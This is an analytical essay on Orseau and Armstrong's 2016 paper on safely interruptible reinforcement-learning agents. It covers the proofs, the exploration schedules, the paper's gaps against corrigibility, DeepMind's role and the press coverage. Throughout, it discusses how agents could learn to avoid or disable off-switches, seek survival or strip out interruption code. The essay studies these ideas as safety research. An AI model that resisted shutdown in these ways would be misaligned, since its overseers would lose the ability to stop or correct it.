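The proof for Q-learning takes only a few lines, because mathematicians had already shown that its estimates converge to the correct values whatever policy produces the data, provided that the agent keeps trying every action in every state. Orseau and Armstrong only had to show that the agent can still do this when it is interrupted, while exploring less and less over time. Its own policy then approaches the optimal one, so Q-learning is safely interruptible in the strong sense. Almost the same argument shows that Safe Sarsa is too. Ordinary Sarsa converges to the values of the interrupted policy, and the two-state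 example shows that these can be the wrong values to act on.

The 2016 paper's proof covers unmodified Q-learning, and the algorithm the paper modifies is Sarsa. *Enter the Matrix* (Riedl and Harrison, 2017) mistakenly describes the technique as a modification of Q-learning.

Whether an agent can be safely interrupted depends on whether the forced action enters its calculation, so the usual summary of the result, that off-policy agents are safe and on-policy agents are not, is also a little too simple. Safe Sarsa still learns the value of the agent's own policy, including its exploratory actions, and leaves out only what the operator imposed. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021) reports that the division between on-policy and off-policy methods does not predict how an agent adapts to changes in its actions. One way of extending Sarsa to such cases matches Q-learning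 in the long run. Another does not, and an agent of that kind tries to disable its off-switch, according to the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022).

The theorems also require an environment with a finite number of states and rewards that stay within fixed limits. What happens next must depend only on the present state and action, and the agent must be able to get from any state to any other. Taken literally, this last condition excludes a remote control that stays crushed for good, since the robot could never return to a state in which the remote control works. The proof can therefore cover a robot that learns to stay indoors, but not permanent sabotage.

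### An ideal agent

Tables of states and actions suit small, closed problems, so Orseau and Armstrong also asked whether an agent that can learn almost anything could be safely interruptible. No computer could run such an agent, but proving that it could have this property would show that intelligence alone does not rule the property out.

The natural candidate was AIXI, an idealised agent defined by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could produce and gives each a starting probability. It updates these probabilities as it makes observations, then plans the actions with the highest expected reward. But it is optimal only relative to its starting probabilities. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) reports that Orseau had already proved that AIXI eventually stops exploring in some environments. It may then keep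 a mistaken belief forever about something it no longer tries, so its behaviour need not approach the optimum even on average.

Lattimore and Hutter designed an agent that keeps exploring. It works from a numbered list of all deterministic computable environments, in which a program determines the result of every action. The agent acts as if it were in the first environment on the list that fits everything it has observed, except during occasional bursts of random actions. At step t, a burst starts with probability 1/t and lasts for log t steps, so the bursts become rarer but longer.

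The bursts have to get longer because an agent can discover some rewards only by repeating an action many times. Suppose the action "up" always gives a reward of 1/2, while "down" gives nothing until the agent has chosen it many times in a row, after which it gives 1 forever. An agent that tries "down" only once in a while will never find this out. But an agent that keeps trying "down" for long stretches will keep losing reward in an environment where "down" never gives any. Lattimore and Hutter use this dilemma to prove that, if the discounting of future rewards is computable, no agent can be optimal in the strong sense in every deterministic computable environment. They could prove only that their own agent is optimal in the weak sense.

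Orseau and Armstrong made this agent start bursts more often, with a probability of about 1/(2√t), and stopped it from changing its plan between bursts. The second change only simplifies the proof. The first matters because interruptions can cut bursts short. At the original rate, θ could rise no faster than 1 − 1/log(log t), so the agent would still ignore about 38% of button presses after a million steps. At the new rate, θ can rise as 1 − 1/log(t + 1).

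Their proof starts from the fact that the agent must eventually settle on one environment. It moves down the list only when an observation contradicts its present choice, and nothing can ever contradict the true environment, so it cannot move past that one. It may stop earlier, at a false environment that happens to fit. The gap between the optimal policy and the agent's own then divides into two parts:

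- the loss from planning for the environment it settled on instead of the true one, which depends on exploration
- the loss from acting at random instead of following that plan, which depends on exploitation.

For the exploration part, suppose the agent has settled on a false environment and, by planning for it, loses a fixed amount of reward on a share of steps that does not shrink to zero. At each of those steps, some sequence of at most τ actions would expose the false environment, where τ is a fixed number. The agent could follow that sequence by luck during a random burst, but only if the burst starts at the right moment, τ steps pass without an interruption, and every random action is the right one.

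At step k, the chance of all three is roughly proportional to

(1/√k) × (1/log k)^τ.

This probability is tiny and keeps shrinking, but slowly enough that its sum over all such steps is infinite. A standard result in probability then implies that the lucky burst will almost certainly happen infinitely often. The agent would therefore have abandoned the false environment, which contradicts the assumption that it had settled there. With the original 1/k in place of 1/√k, the sum would be finite for any τ above 1, and the argument would fail.

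The exploitation part is easier. Over a million steps, the agent starts about 1,000 bursts, none longer than 14 steps, so it spends at most 1.4% of its time acting at random. That share falls towards zero over time, and so does the share of steps close enough to the next burst to lose noticeable value. The average loss therefore tends to zero as well.

The result is "weak" because the agent may go on making serious mistakes forever, as long as they take up a share of its time that shrinks toward zero. Even one such mistake can be disastrous if the agent is near a cliff. The theorem covers only deterministic environments, so it does not apply to a world with real chance in it, although it does apply to one where a program generates weather that only looks random.

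Lattimore and Hutter also point out that an agent can blunder into an inescapable "hell" and still count as optimal, because from then on no other policy could do better. Safe interruptibility shares this weakness because it uses the same kind of comparison.

In one respect, this agent is a good counter-example to the worry that a superintelligent agent would resist being shut down. It plans ahead, as Omohundro's chess robot does, and is far more capable than any real system. But its plans concern only the environment, and the interruption is not part of the environment. When it predicts the results of an action, it assumes that it will choose all its later actions itself. Omohundro's robot resists because it can foresee its own shutdown, which Orseau and Armstrong's agent has no way to represent.

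Yudkowsky (2017), in *Interruptibility*, makes a similar objection. He calls the paper groundbreaking but says it doesn't cover an intelligent system that realises it must keep operating to achieve its goals. Interruptibility, he argues, changes only what happens after an actual interruption, so it cannot help if an agent foresees one before anybody has switched it off. This is slightly unfair to the theorem about the ideal agent, because that agent plans and doesn't just repeat whatever worked last time. But he is right about the central point. The theorem shows that a highly intelligent agent can be indifferent to a button if the designers can keep the button out of its model of the world, but not how they could do so.

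### How often the agent must ignore the button

Orseau and Armstrong give two schedules for θ that work for Q-learning and Safe Sarsa. The first sets θ to 1 − c′/log t, where t is the number of steps so far. The second sets θ to 1 − c′/√n, where n is the number of times the agent has been in its current state. The constant c′ can be any number greater than 0 and up to 1. The agent's ordinary exploration must decrease at a matching rate.

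With the first schedule and a c′ of 1, the agent still ignores about 7% of button presses after a million steps and almost 5% after a billion. The figure doesn't fall to 1% until about 3 × 10^43 steps. The agent makes a fresh draw at every step, so an operator who keeps pressing will soon get a response. The fresh draws also mean that, at the 7% rate, a robot the operator tries to hold still for 100 steps will act on its own choice in about seven of them.

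V_V, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, raised the difficulty when Orseau and Armstrong's announcement appeared there in 2016. V_V wrote that the agent learns a biased model of the world if θ rises too quickly and is unsafe if θ rises too slowly. To learn what happens after someone presses the switch, the agent must sometimes ignore it, "which means that you can't trust the interruption switch as a failsafe mechanism". V_V was unsure whether this was a technicality or a fundamental problem.

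Another reader asked why θ was allowed to be zero. The authors' side replied that they were "working on the theta problem at the moment". They could not set θ to 1 because they had defined interruptibility in terms of convergence to optimal behaviour, which requires enough exploration. But they wanted operators to be able to interrupt the agent in practice, so θ had to tend to 1. The paper lists a faster schedule as an open question.

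Riedl and Harrison wrote that the method works only on a slow enough schedule, and that engineers would have to find the schedule by experiment, which limits the method's use. Their claim about experiments is too strong, because the 2016 paper's two schedules work in any environment that meets its conditions. Engineers would need experiments only to find out how much faster θ could rise in a particular case. El Mhamdi and colleagues, who use similar schedules, defend their slowness because the schedules must work even if the operator tries to interrupt every agent at every step. They say a faster rate may be enough in practice.

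The objection is also weaker than it seems from the 7% figure, because designers can choose a smaller c′. If c′ is 0.01, the agent ignores only 0.07% of presses after a million steps, and the theorem still holds. However, a smaller c′ slows learning. For example, a robot might have four possible actions and be in a state where the operator always tries to interrupt it. If c′ and the matching constant for the robot's experiments are both 1, the chance that it will try a particular action it does not currently favour is about 1 in 760 per visit after a million steps. Lowering c′ to 0.01 reduces that chance to about 1 in 76,000.

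An agent that has finished learning can obey every interruption. Orseau and Armstrong prove that the optimal policy is safely interruptible whatever θ is, so designers could train an agent without interruptions and then set θ to 1. The trade-off affects agents that must keep learning in the places where people interrupt them. Those are often the places where the operator has most reason to fear what the agent will try next, so V_V's point seems to me a real limit on the method.

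### Rewards, time limits and policy search

Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designers have written a correct reward function. This fits the warehouse robot, whose rewards were sensible, but it fits less well with the paper's other use for the button, stopping a robot that is misbehaving. Suppose a delivery robot's reward function doesn't penalize driving over flower beds, and the operator stops the robot whenever it does so. A safely interruptible robot is deliberately designed not to learn from these interruptions. If the operator goes away, it will drive over the flower beds, because that is the optimal policy under its rewards. Interruptions can prevent damage at the time, but the designers would have to correct the reward function themselves.

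The guarantee also holds only in the limit. It doesn't specify how many steps an agent needs to become safe, and an agent that is still learning may avoid interruptions for a while without violating the definition. Interruptions can affect the order in which an agent learns even if they don't affect what it eventually learns. El Mhamdi and colleagues note that interruptions can push agents towards particular states, so that some estimates get more updates than others.

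Orseau and Armstrong also say it is unclear whether policy search can easily be made safe. Policy search algorithms adjust a policy directly, according to how much reward it earns, and need not keep a separate estimate for each action. Safe Sarsa works by replacing the forced action in a formula, and a method that judges a policy by its total reward may have no such term to replace. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which introduced a set of small test environments, describes both Sarsa and policy gradient, a common form of policy search, as unsafe but sometimes repairable. It cites the 2016 paper for this, but that paper proves the repair only for Sarsa.

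Scheduled interruptions raise a different problem. If the operator switches a robot off at 2 a.m. every night, then at 1.59 the robot should put down whatever it is carrying. A robot that acts as if nobody will ever interrupt it again has no reason to do so. Orseau and Armstrong thought this might need "a completely different solution".

### Safe interruptibility and corrigibility

Soares and colleagues' five criteria for a shutdown button are a stricter test. The comparison is inexact, because their criteria apply to an agent's utility function, while the 2016 result concerns what an agent learns.

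The result best meets the criterion that an agent should otherwise pursue its normal goals. This criterion is close to the definition of safe interruptibility, and the theorems prove it in the strong sense for Q-learning and Safe Sarsa. The agent also has no lasting reason to prevent or cause an interruption, at least in environments that meet the paper's conditions.

The agent has no reason to protect the button, as was also true of Armstrong's indifferent AI of 2010. If the remote control lies on the shortest route to the boxes, the robot may drive over it.

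Soares and colleagues also wanted the agent to have a reason to shut down when someone presses the button. A safely interruptible agent doesn't need one, because the interruption policy takes over its actions. This override happens with probability θ, and only while the interruption mechanism is intact.

The result does not address the criterion about building other agents. The mathematical operator INT changes the policy of one agent, and anything that agent builds is part of its environment. If a second robot without a stop button would help bring in more boxes, the optimal policy may be to build one. A human operator could then interrupt the first robot while the second kept working.

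Corrigibility in the wider sense also requires honesty towards the programmers and a tendency to repair broken safety measures or report them. A safely interruptible agent that noticed a fault in its stop button would have no motive to report it. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) similarly concludes that utility indifference and interruptibility remove some of the incentives around shutdown but do not ensure that an agent is honest or that its successors inherit the property. Yudkowsky adds that a sufficiently advanced agent that knew about its interruptibility code would have no reason to keep it.

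## What DeepMind contributed to the paper

DeepMind's clearest contribution to *Safely Interruptible Agents* was Orseau's working time. There is little evidence about how he and Armstrong came to work together. There is far more about Orseau's work before he joined the company, and it suggests that he brought most of his share of the ideas with him.

### The record of the collaboration

The paper lists Orseau first and Armstrong second, which is not alphabetical order. In machine learning the first author has usually done the most work, so the order suggests, but doesn't prove, that Orseau did more than Armstrong.

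In a one-sentence acknowledgement, Orseau and Armstrong thank Alexander Tamas and "many people at FHI, MIRI and Google DeepMind". Armstrong's Oxford fellowship is named after Tamas, an investor, so the only person they name is connected to the Oxford side of the collaboration. Because they name nobody at DeepMind, it is impossible to tell whether Orseau's colleagues there checked a proof, suggested an example or just listened.

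The two men's remarks in the Future of Humanity Institute's announcement are warm but not much more specific. Armstrong said he had had "a really illuminating time" writing the paper and hoped to work again with Orseau and others at DeepMind. Orseau praised Armstrong's technical skills, which is evidence against the simplest guess, that Oxford supplied the question and DeepMind the proofs. The evidence is weak, though, because people seldom belittle their co-authors in a press announcement.

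There appears to be no public record of who did which part, but Armstrong's and Orseau's earlier work allows a guess. Armstrong had written about compensating agents for interruptions, and he worked out the example showing why interrupted episodes should not be deleted. Orseau specialised in idealised agents, so he probably led the proof about the agent that no computer could run. Either of them could have come up with the paper's central idea, that an interruption should change the agent's behaviour and not its environment.

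It is also unclear when they started. Armstrong did not thank Orseau in his 2015 paper, but *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016), which Orseau co-authored, credits Armstrong with helping to develop one of its examples. That paper first appeared in February 2016, three months before the conference accepted *Safely Interruptible Agents*.

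### Where the ingredients came from

The question came from Armstrong's side. "Safely Interruptible Agents" cites his compensatory rewards as the first attempt to answer it, although its reference list mistakenly pairs the title of his 2010 report, *Utility indifference*, with the 2015 workshop for which he wrote a different paper.

The paper's interruption scheme resembles the "options" that Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh described in 1999. An option is a course of action that lasts for several steps, such as walking to a door. Both have a rule for when the agent may start and a policy for it to follow. An option also has a rule for when to stop, which an interruption scheme doesn't need because the agent makes a new random draw at every step to determine whether it follows the interruption policy. Another difference is that an agent chooses an option because it expects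 to gain from it, whereas an operator imposes an interruption on the agent.

The proofs for Q-learning and Safe Sarsa depend on earlier convergence results. In 1994, Tommi Jaakkola, Michael Jordan and Singh showed that the error in a program's repeatedly revised estimates shrinks to zero if each revision reduces it by a fixed proportion on average, apart from some noise that dies away, and if the learning rates fall at a suitable speed. In 2000, Singh, Jaakkola and two colleagues showed how an agent can explore forever, but less and less often, and still end up with the optimal policy. Orseau and Armstrong had to adapt this to an agent that can explore only when it is ignoring its stop button.

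Suppose such an agent has four possible actions and is visiting a state for the nth time, and the operator always tries to interrupt it there. On one of the paper's two schedules, with both constants set to 1, it ignores the button with probability 1/√n and experiments with probability 1/√n. The chance that it tries any particular action is therefore at least

(1/4) × (1/√n) × (1/√n) = 1/(4n).

Over many visits these chances add up to 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/12 + …, which grows without limit, so the agent will almost certainly try every action infinitely often. If both probabilities fell as 1/n, the sum would be finite and the argument would fail. Splitting the 1/n between the two probabilities is neat, but the proof uses a method that was already 16 years old.

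The theorem about the ideal agent has a longer history, to which Orseau contributed early. Hutter had conjectured that AIXI would come to act optimally, on average, in every computable environment. Orseau's 2010 paper *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* disproved this, both for AIXI and for any similar agent that starts from a fixed set of probabilities. Lattimore and Hutter set out to extend his result and arrived at the agent that explores in bursts.

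Five years later, Orseau and Armstrong modified that agent and reused much of its proof. Of the five lemmas in this part of their paper, one is Lattimore and Hutter's own and two adapt theirs, with a correction to a minor mistake in the original. For AIXI's failure, they cite Orseau's later journal article, *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions* (2013).

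The reference list has 20 entries in all. None of them is DeepMind research, and Orseau's own two date from his years in Paris.

### Orseau before DeepMind

In 2007 Orseau finished his doctorate and became an associate professor at AgroParisTech, a Paris college for agriculture and the life sciences. He still held the post in September 2013, when MIRI published Muehlhauser's (2013) interview with him, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*. He had moved to DeepMind by February 2016.

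In 2011 Orseau and Mark Ring, of a research institute near Lugano, wrote two papers about AIXI-like agents whose programs are part of the world they act in. In the first, *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (Orseau and Ring), an agent can modify its own program, and the environment can read the program but not change it. In the second, *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau), the environment can rewrite the program too, and the agent has a "delusion box", which lets it replace its observations with ones it likes better.

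A reinforcement learning agent will use the box to give itself the maximum reward of 1 at every step, once it is confident enough that the box exists. Suppose that, if the box exists, the agent would earn an average reward of 0.5 without using it. If the agent puts the probability that the box exists at 2/3, using the box is worth at least 2/3, and leaving it alone is worth at most (2/3 × 0.5) + (1/3 × 1) = 2/3. At any higher probability, the agent will use the box.

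From then on, the agent can lose reward only if something damages its program. Ring and Orseau conclude that, under reasonable conditions, it may behave exactly like an agent whose only task is to survive. This amounts to an argument that a reward-seeking agent could resist being switched off, although they were not writing about off-switches. Orseau had reached a conclusion much like Omohundro's by a different argument.

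Another of their examples is closer to the warehouse robot. The agent values only the survival of its original program. Whenever it takes action 0, the environment deletes the program for one step and then restores it, while action 1 is always safe. Ring and Orseau argue that the agent will eventually give up action 0 for good, so it would never find out if the deletions stopped. They used the example to make a point about exploration, but it also describes an agent that learns from brief shutdowns to avoid whatever caused them.

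Orseau came near the subject again in the interview, when he told Muehlhauser that the standard theory places an agent's mind outside the world, where nothing can interfere with it. A real agent, he said, is a program on a computer. If somebody tampers with it, it may choose its actions differently from how it assumed it would, which is a fair description of an interruption. In 2013 Orseau regarded this mismatch as a complication that theorists ought to face. The 2016 paper deliberately uses it, because an agent that expects to choose all its own actions has no reason to plan around a button.

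He also said in the interview that he preferred simple, general designs with a proof of convergence or of some other important property, and *Safely Interruptible Agents* is work of that kind.

Orseau's interest in how agents react to interference therefore predates his job at DeepMind. MIRI, to which Armstrong also belonged, knew about it by 2013. But Orseau's papers with Ring include no human operator, and they deal with ideal agents rather than everyday algorithms such as Q-learning and Sarsa. The idea of an operator could easily have come from Armstrong, who had been writing about detonators and off-buttons since 2010. The use of everyday algorithms may owe something to DeepMind, where Orseau's colleagues trained reinforcement learning agents.

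### What the company supplied

The paper needed very little that only a company could provide. Its two figures are small diagrams of the warehouse task and the two-state example, and it contains no data, simulations or experiments. One of DeepMind's best-known learning programs, which used a form of Q-learning to play Atari games, would have been an obvious one to test, but Orseau and Armstrong neither tested nor cited it. Their proof would not have covered the program anyway, because the program kept its estimates in a neural network instead of a table.

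DeepMind paid Orseau and let him spend his time on a theorem with no obvious use in a product. AgroParisTech had also employed him while he did theoretical work, for at least six years. But French associate professors have to teach, so moving to DeepMind may have given him more time for research.

The company was also an unusually good place to work on his kind of theory. Shane Legg, one of its founders, had worked on universal agents before he started it, and probably few other employers had anyone so senior who knew this small field first-hand. Lattimore and Hutter use a 2006 argument of Legg's to show that no computable agent can be asymptotically optimal. For any computable policy, one can construct an environment that rewards the agent only when it does something the policy would not do.

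Orseau's collaborators on the theory mostly worked elsewhere, however. The Thompson sampling paper had four authors, and he was the only one at DeepMind. Jan Leike and Hutter were at the Australian National University, and Lattimore was at the University of Alberta. Their agent picks an environment at random, weighted by the probability it currently assigns to each, acts for a while as though that environment were the true one, and then picks again. Leike and colleagues prove that the expected gap between this agent's performance and the best possible performance shrinks to zero, even in environments that involve chance, which the theorem about the interruptible ideal agent does not cover.

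Around the time he was working on interruptions, Orseau was also continuing his research from Paris with the academics who had taken it up. DeepMind gave him time for both, and its name helped the interruption paper find readers.

### The seminars and the 2020 paper

In the 2016 announcement, Orseau said there was "no doubt" that the Future of Humanity Institute and DeepMind would work together again. Soon afterwards, the two organisations were holding monthly seminars for their safety researchers. The institute reported this in a short, undated notice written after the June 2016 conference. It had just hosted one of the seminars for the first time. According to the notice, Orseau and Armstrong were collaborating on interruptible agents "among other topics". Orseau was also working with Leike, who was by then at the institute. Their paper on Thompson sampling had won the best student paper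 prize at the June conference.

The institutions had a working relationship, but it did not come to dominate Armstrong's research. He wrote his 2017 papers on compensatory rewards and indifference alone or with O'Rourke, who was not at DeepMind.

Armstrong and Orseau published together again in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020). Leike had moved again, to DeepMind, and Legg was the fourth author. The paper deals with agents that act on values while still learning them from people, which was the subject of Armstrong's own 2015 paper.

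Its main example is a child who asks a parent for career advice and accepts the first answer as final. Becoming a banker brings a reward of 10 and becoming a doctor brings 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the career by choosing which parent to ask. Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process "riggable". In an unriggable process, the agent's actions cannot change the average of the reward functions it may end up with. This is very close to the rule Armstrong had called conservation of expected ethics.

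Unriggability is not always enough. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays White or Black in a game of chess, and its goal is for that side to win. Before the toss, the agent can swap the goals without swapping the sides, so that its goal becomes to lose. Each goal still has a 50% chance, so the process is unriggable, but the agent will make the swap because losing is much easier than winning. Armstrong and colleagues therefore define a stricter property, "uninfluenceable", for processes in which the agent only discovers facts that its actions cannot change.

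One of their experiments has the same structure as Armstrong's Cake or Death. The agent moves around a grid of 12 squares, with a parent on either side, money to the north and a stethoscope to the south. Both parents would say "doctor" if asked. Until the agent asks, it gives each career a weight of 0.5, so the money appears to be worth 0.5 × 10, less 0.1 for the move, or 4.9. If it asked, it could get at most 1, for the stethoscope. It learns to go for the money without asking, which earns −0.1 when scored by the answer the parents would have given.

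The remedy is to define the correct reward function as the one the agent would have learned by following a fixed default policy, such as walking straight to the mother. An agent built this way goes directly to the stethoscope and earns 0.9. The researchers ran Q-learning 1,000 times for each set-up, but the agent had only 36 possible states, so an ordinary laptop could have run the experiments.

Three of the four authors were DeepMind researchers, but the 2020 work did not need much computing power, and it developed questions Armstrong had raised at Oxford. DeepMind's role had grown in one respect. Orseau and Armstrong had thanked people at DeepMind in 2016, while Armstrong and his colleagues in 2020 listed the company itself as a supporter of the work, alongside MIRI, the Leverhulme Trust and a research programme in Tamas's name.

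## How the press and researchers received the paper

Newspapers and technology sites were writing about *Safely Interruptible Agents* by early June 2016, three weeks before the conference in New York. Most described it as a kill switch that Google was building for dangerous AI. In a newsletter that the Future of Life Institute republished, MIRI listed seven outlets, including BBC News, Motherboard and Computerworld, and called the coverage "often hyperbolic". The following year, El Mhamdi and colleagues at the Swiss university EPFL called the "big red button" description misleading. They wrote that the technical challenge is to train an agent that doesn't learn to avoid a kill switch, not to install one.

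### What the stories reported

Business Insider's headline, *Google has developed a 'big red button'*, was much less accurate than the article under it. Google had not developed a button, and the reporter didn't claim that it had. According to the article, DeepMind and Oxford scientists had a "framework" for repeatedly interrupting an AI without teaching it to prevent or induce interruptions. Q-learning already allowed this, and Sarsa could be modified fairly easily to do the same. The reporter also wrote that the researchers admitted they did not know whether all algorithms could be made safe so easily.

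The mistakes in the text were small. The reporter credited the paper to Orseau, Armstrong and "several others", but Orseau and Armstrong were the only authors. The reporter also wrote that agents should not learn "to prevent, or seek to prevent" humans from taking control, which leaves out agents that would seek interruption.

Anthony Cuthbertson went further in Newsweek. He began with Bostrom's warning that superintelligent machines might wipe out humanity, noted that Elon Musk had just hinted that Google was the only AI company that worried him, and then presented Google's button as the answer. He wrote that the paper's methods "could one day save the world". He credited them to researchers from Google DeepMind and did not mention Armstrong or Oxford, so readers could not tell from the article that one of the two authors worked at Bostrom's institute.

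The writer for Gizmodo Australia credited both institutions and said the paper investigates "how to turn off AI", using maths that "99 per cent of us will never understand". A few lines later, the writer quoted the abstract's sentence on the real aim, which is to make sure an agent will not learn to prevent or seek interruption.

eWeek's *Google, Oxford Researchers Study Way to Stop AI Systems From Misbehaving* (2016) gave one of the fullest explanations. The writer called the research "what amounts to a kill switch" and mentioned HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, but also described the warehouse robot, the rain and the bias that repeated interruptions cause. The article named both authors. Near the end, the writer confused the paper's result with MIRI's account of corrigibility and so promised a system that recognises its own flaws and helps people deal with them,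 neither of which a safely interruptible agent has to do.

### The kill switch and the actual claim

Orseau and Armstrong assumed that the button worked and asked what an agent would learn from its use. In the paper's warehouse example, the kill switch is whatever the operator uses to stop the robot when it rains. The theorems are about how the robot behaves on the next dry day, after the operator has stopped it many times.

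The paper aims to keep a robot from learning to disable its off switch. It offers no help with a robot that has already learned to do so, though some writers thought it did. According to IBTimes UK's *Google working on emergency killswitch for rouge AI systems*, the fail-safe would let an operator shut down a machine "that learnt to ignore commands". TechCentral.ie's *Google DeepMind’s kill switch research may ease AI fears* (2016) presented a scenario in which a smart machine had overridden its off button and humans needed another way to regain control. TechRadar's *Don't panic* placed the work inside the DeepMind system that had recently won at Go, although the paper describes no working system.

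The authors deserve some of the blame. The "big red button" that journalists wrote about is in the paper's abstract. Orseau's explanation to the press may also have caused some confusion. He emailed it to Business Insider, whose reporter had written the first version of the story before reaching either author. The explanation appears in a later version, which the World Economic Forum republished as *What if robots decide they want to take control?*. Orseau wrote that an agent that expects a reward but can predict its own shutdown will resist in order to get the reward. He said the framework lets a supervisor take control for a while and make the agent "believe it *chooses* to shut down itself".

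The press took up the idea of tricking the agent. Popular Science's *Google Considers Making A “Big Red Button” To Stop Dangerous A.I* concluded that the machine "would need to be tricked", and compared the stop signal to the code words that control a character in the Captain America films. ITPro's *Google's big red button should stop AI becoming too powerful* said the agent would shut down because it believed it would get an "award" for doing so.

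The paper adds no such reward and leaves the agent's rewards unchanged. Describing the method as a trick is more accurate, because the mathematics treats an interruption as a change in the agent's own behaviour, but that description doesn't explain why Sarsa had to be modified.

Orseau's email also describes an agent that foresees its shutdown, like Omohundro's chess robot and unlike the warehouse robot. A journalist who relied on the email could hardly have told the two problems apart.

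Some of the brief coverage was accurate. The World Economic Forum's *Now scientists are building a ‘kill switch’ for Artificial Intelligence* (2016) has the usual headline, but it explains that a machine may learn to avoid interruption if an operator keeps it from an action for which it expects a reward. The best headline was EEWorld's *Google Wants to Teach AI Not to Disarm Its Own Kill Switch*, which describes the paper roughly correctly but credits only Google.

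### How far Google's name drove the attention

At least eleven headlines about the paper named Google. Only eWeek's also mentioned Oxford, and none named Orseau or Armstrong. Android Authority's *Google making it possible to securely stop AI robots from causing harm* (2016), published on 4 June, described DeepMind as "in charge of this study". The headlines indicate what editors thought would attract readers, but they are not eleven independent judgements, because technology sites often follow one another's stories.

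Oxford's own publicists apparently also emphasized DeepMind's role. The Oxford Martin School's *Researchers collaborate with Google DeepMind on artificial intelligence safety*, posted on 8 June 2016, names the company in its headline but not the university.

Reporters also wrote about DeepMind's owner, Google. The Business Insider article covers Google's purchase of DeepMind for a reported £400 million and the AI ethics board that DeepMind's founders had made a condition of the sale. The reporter complained that the board's membership "remains a mystery". Newspapers were more interested in a paper about controlling AI if it came from a company that people feared might lose control of AI.

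Besides DeepMind, the press was interested in Bostrom, who had become well known for his book *Superintelligence*. Business Insider, Newsweek, Gizmodo Australia and Popular Science all discussed him. He was connected to Armstrong's side of the collaboration, so reporters could have written about him even without DeepMind's involvement. They could also have found the paper without the company, since the copy that Business Insider described was on MIRI's website.

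Armstrong's earlier work offers a rough comparison. His 2010 report and the 2015 corrigibility paper dealt with much the same problem but had no DeepMind author, and neither seems to have received much newspaper coverage. Six years after Armstrong wrote about the detonator, Cuthbertson wrote in Newsweek that researchers from Google DeepMind had "now put forward the idea of an off switch".

But the papers differ in more than DeepMind's name. The first was a five-page technical report, and the second was a workshop paper that left its main problem unsolved. "Safely Interruptible Agents" was peer-reviewed, claimed a solution and came out soon after victory at Go had made DeepMind famous.

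Google's name probably accounts for much of the coverage of *Safely Interruptible Agents*, but the coverage also depended on a subject that was easy to illustrate with a photograph of a button. The Thompson sampling paper that Orseau wrote with Leike, Lattimore and Hutter also had a DeepMind author, and it won a prize at the same conference, yet it does not seem to have reached the newspapers.

### The first readers' questions

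Readers commenting on the authors' online announcement soon noticed that the press accounts differed from the paper. One asked Armstrong whether the paper was really about turning off a rogue AI. As this reader understood it, the method only helped the AI avoid a particular kind of distraction during training. It did not make an AI indifferent to interruption or keep it from learning about the button, and being able to carry out the interruption was a separate issue.

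This summary is better than most journalists', but it understates the result. In the environments the theorem covers, a Q-learning robot that has learned the right values is in effect indifferent to the button.

Apart from how often the agent must ignore its button, readers mainly worried about whether it could reason about off switches. One reader imagined an AI that escapes, reads the paper on the internet and decides to kill everyone in case they have installed a switch it doesn't know about. Someone replied that such an AI desperately needs an off switch, and was told that this assumes off switches help.

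The Popular Science writer had a milder version of the same worry, that a sufficiently advanced AI could read the study and remove the interruption policy. The agents in the theorems can't do this, but a system that reads research papers might. In 2017, Yudkowsky made a more careful version of the objection that the magazine writer and a forum commenter had raised within weeks of the paper's release.

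### How later researchers describe the result

El Mhamdi and colleagues were among the first researchers to build on the paper, extending it to systems with several agents. They described its goal as building agents that learn how their environment works without learning the pattern of interruptions. They also pointed out that the definition of safe interruptibility concerns the policy an agent has learned "after arbitrarily many steps".

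Researchers still cite the paper ten years later. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) cites it along with the 2015 corrigibility paper and Orseau and Ring's work on self-modification.

In *Corrigibility Transformation* (2026), Rubi Hudson of the University of Toronto is more specific about the 2016 paper's limits, writing that Orseau and Armstrong aimed to define a corrigible policy, not a corrigible reward function. This is accurate because, in the paper's warehouse example, the operator's signal changes the robot's actions but its rewards still depend only on the boxes it handles.

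Hudson adds that the approach works only if the agent's representation of the state of the world includes neither the agent nor the shutdown signals. This seems right about the agent but too strict about the signals, because in El Mhamdi and colleagues' version the agent observes the button and Q-learning is still safely interruptible.

More surprisingly, Hudson's summary leaves out what the agent learns, which is the part that needed a proof and that the newspapers also tended to miss. The summary describes a policy that pursues its original goal until it receives a signal to shut down, and then shuts down, a description that fits any machine with a working stop button.

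In *The Law of Stop* (2026), Oren Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, includes the paper among the "foundational findings" on resistance to shutdown. He reports that repeated interruptions can teach a reinforcement learning agent to avoid or seek them, and that only some algorithms can be made safely interruptible. The second claim is slightly too strong, because Orseau and Armstrong proved their result for a few algorithms and left open whether the others could be made safely interruptible. Neither Perez nor Hudson, in summarising the result, mentions that it holds only in the limit, which an engineer might consider the most important qualification.

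Perez also cites the paper, along with later work, for the prediction that a capable agent could model the mechanisms meant to stop it and act to defeat them. The prediction is Omohundro's, though Orseau and Armstrong discuss it.

Like El Mhamdi and colleagues, Perez dislikes the phrase "kill switch". They disliked it because they thought the learning was harder to get right than the switch. But Perez thinks it makes stopping a machine sound like a job for engineers alone, when somebody must also decide who may stop it, what evidence they need, and who is responsible if the stop fails or comes too late.

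Perez's data also cast some doubt on the claim that installing a kill switch is no technical challenge. He had two language models from different laboratories classify some 1,400 incidents in which AI caused harm. They classified about 80% of the 1,213 he kept as cases where nobody had stopped the system. Where a stop would have been possible, the obstacle for deepfakes, fraud and similar harms was mostly a lack of legal authority. For physical harms and systems that act on their own, it was mostly a lack of technical means. The models may be wrong about what would have been possible, but if the pattern is right, the journalists of 2016 were writing about a real problem, though not the one the paper addressed.

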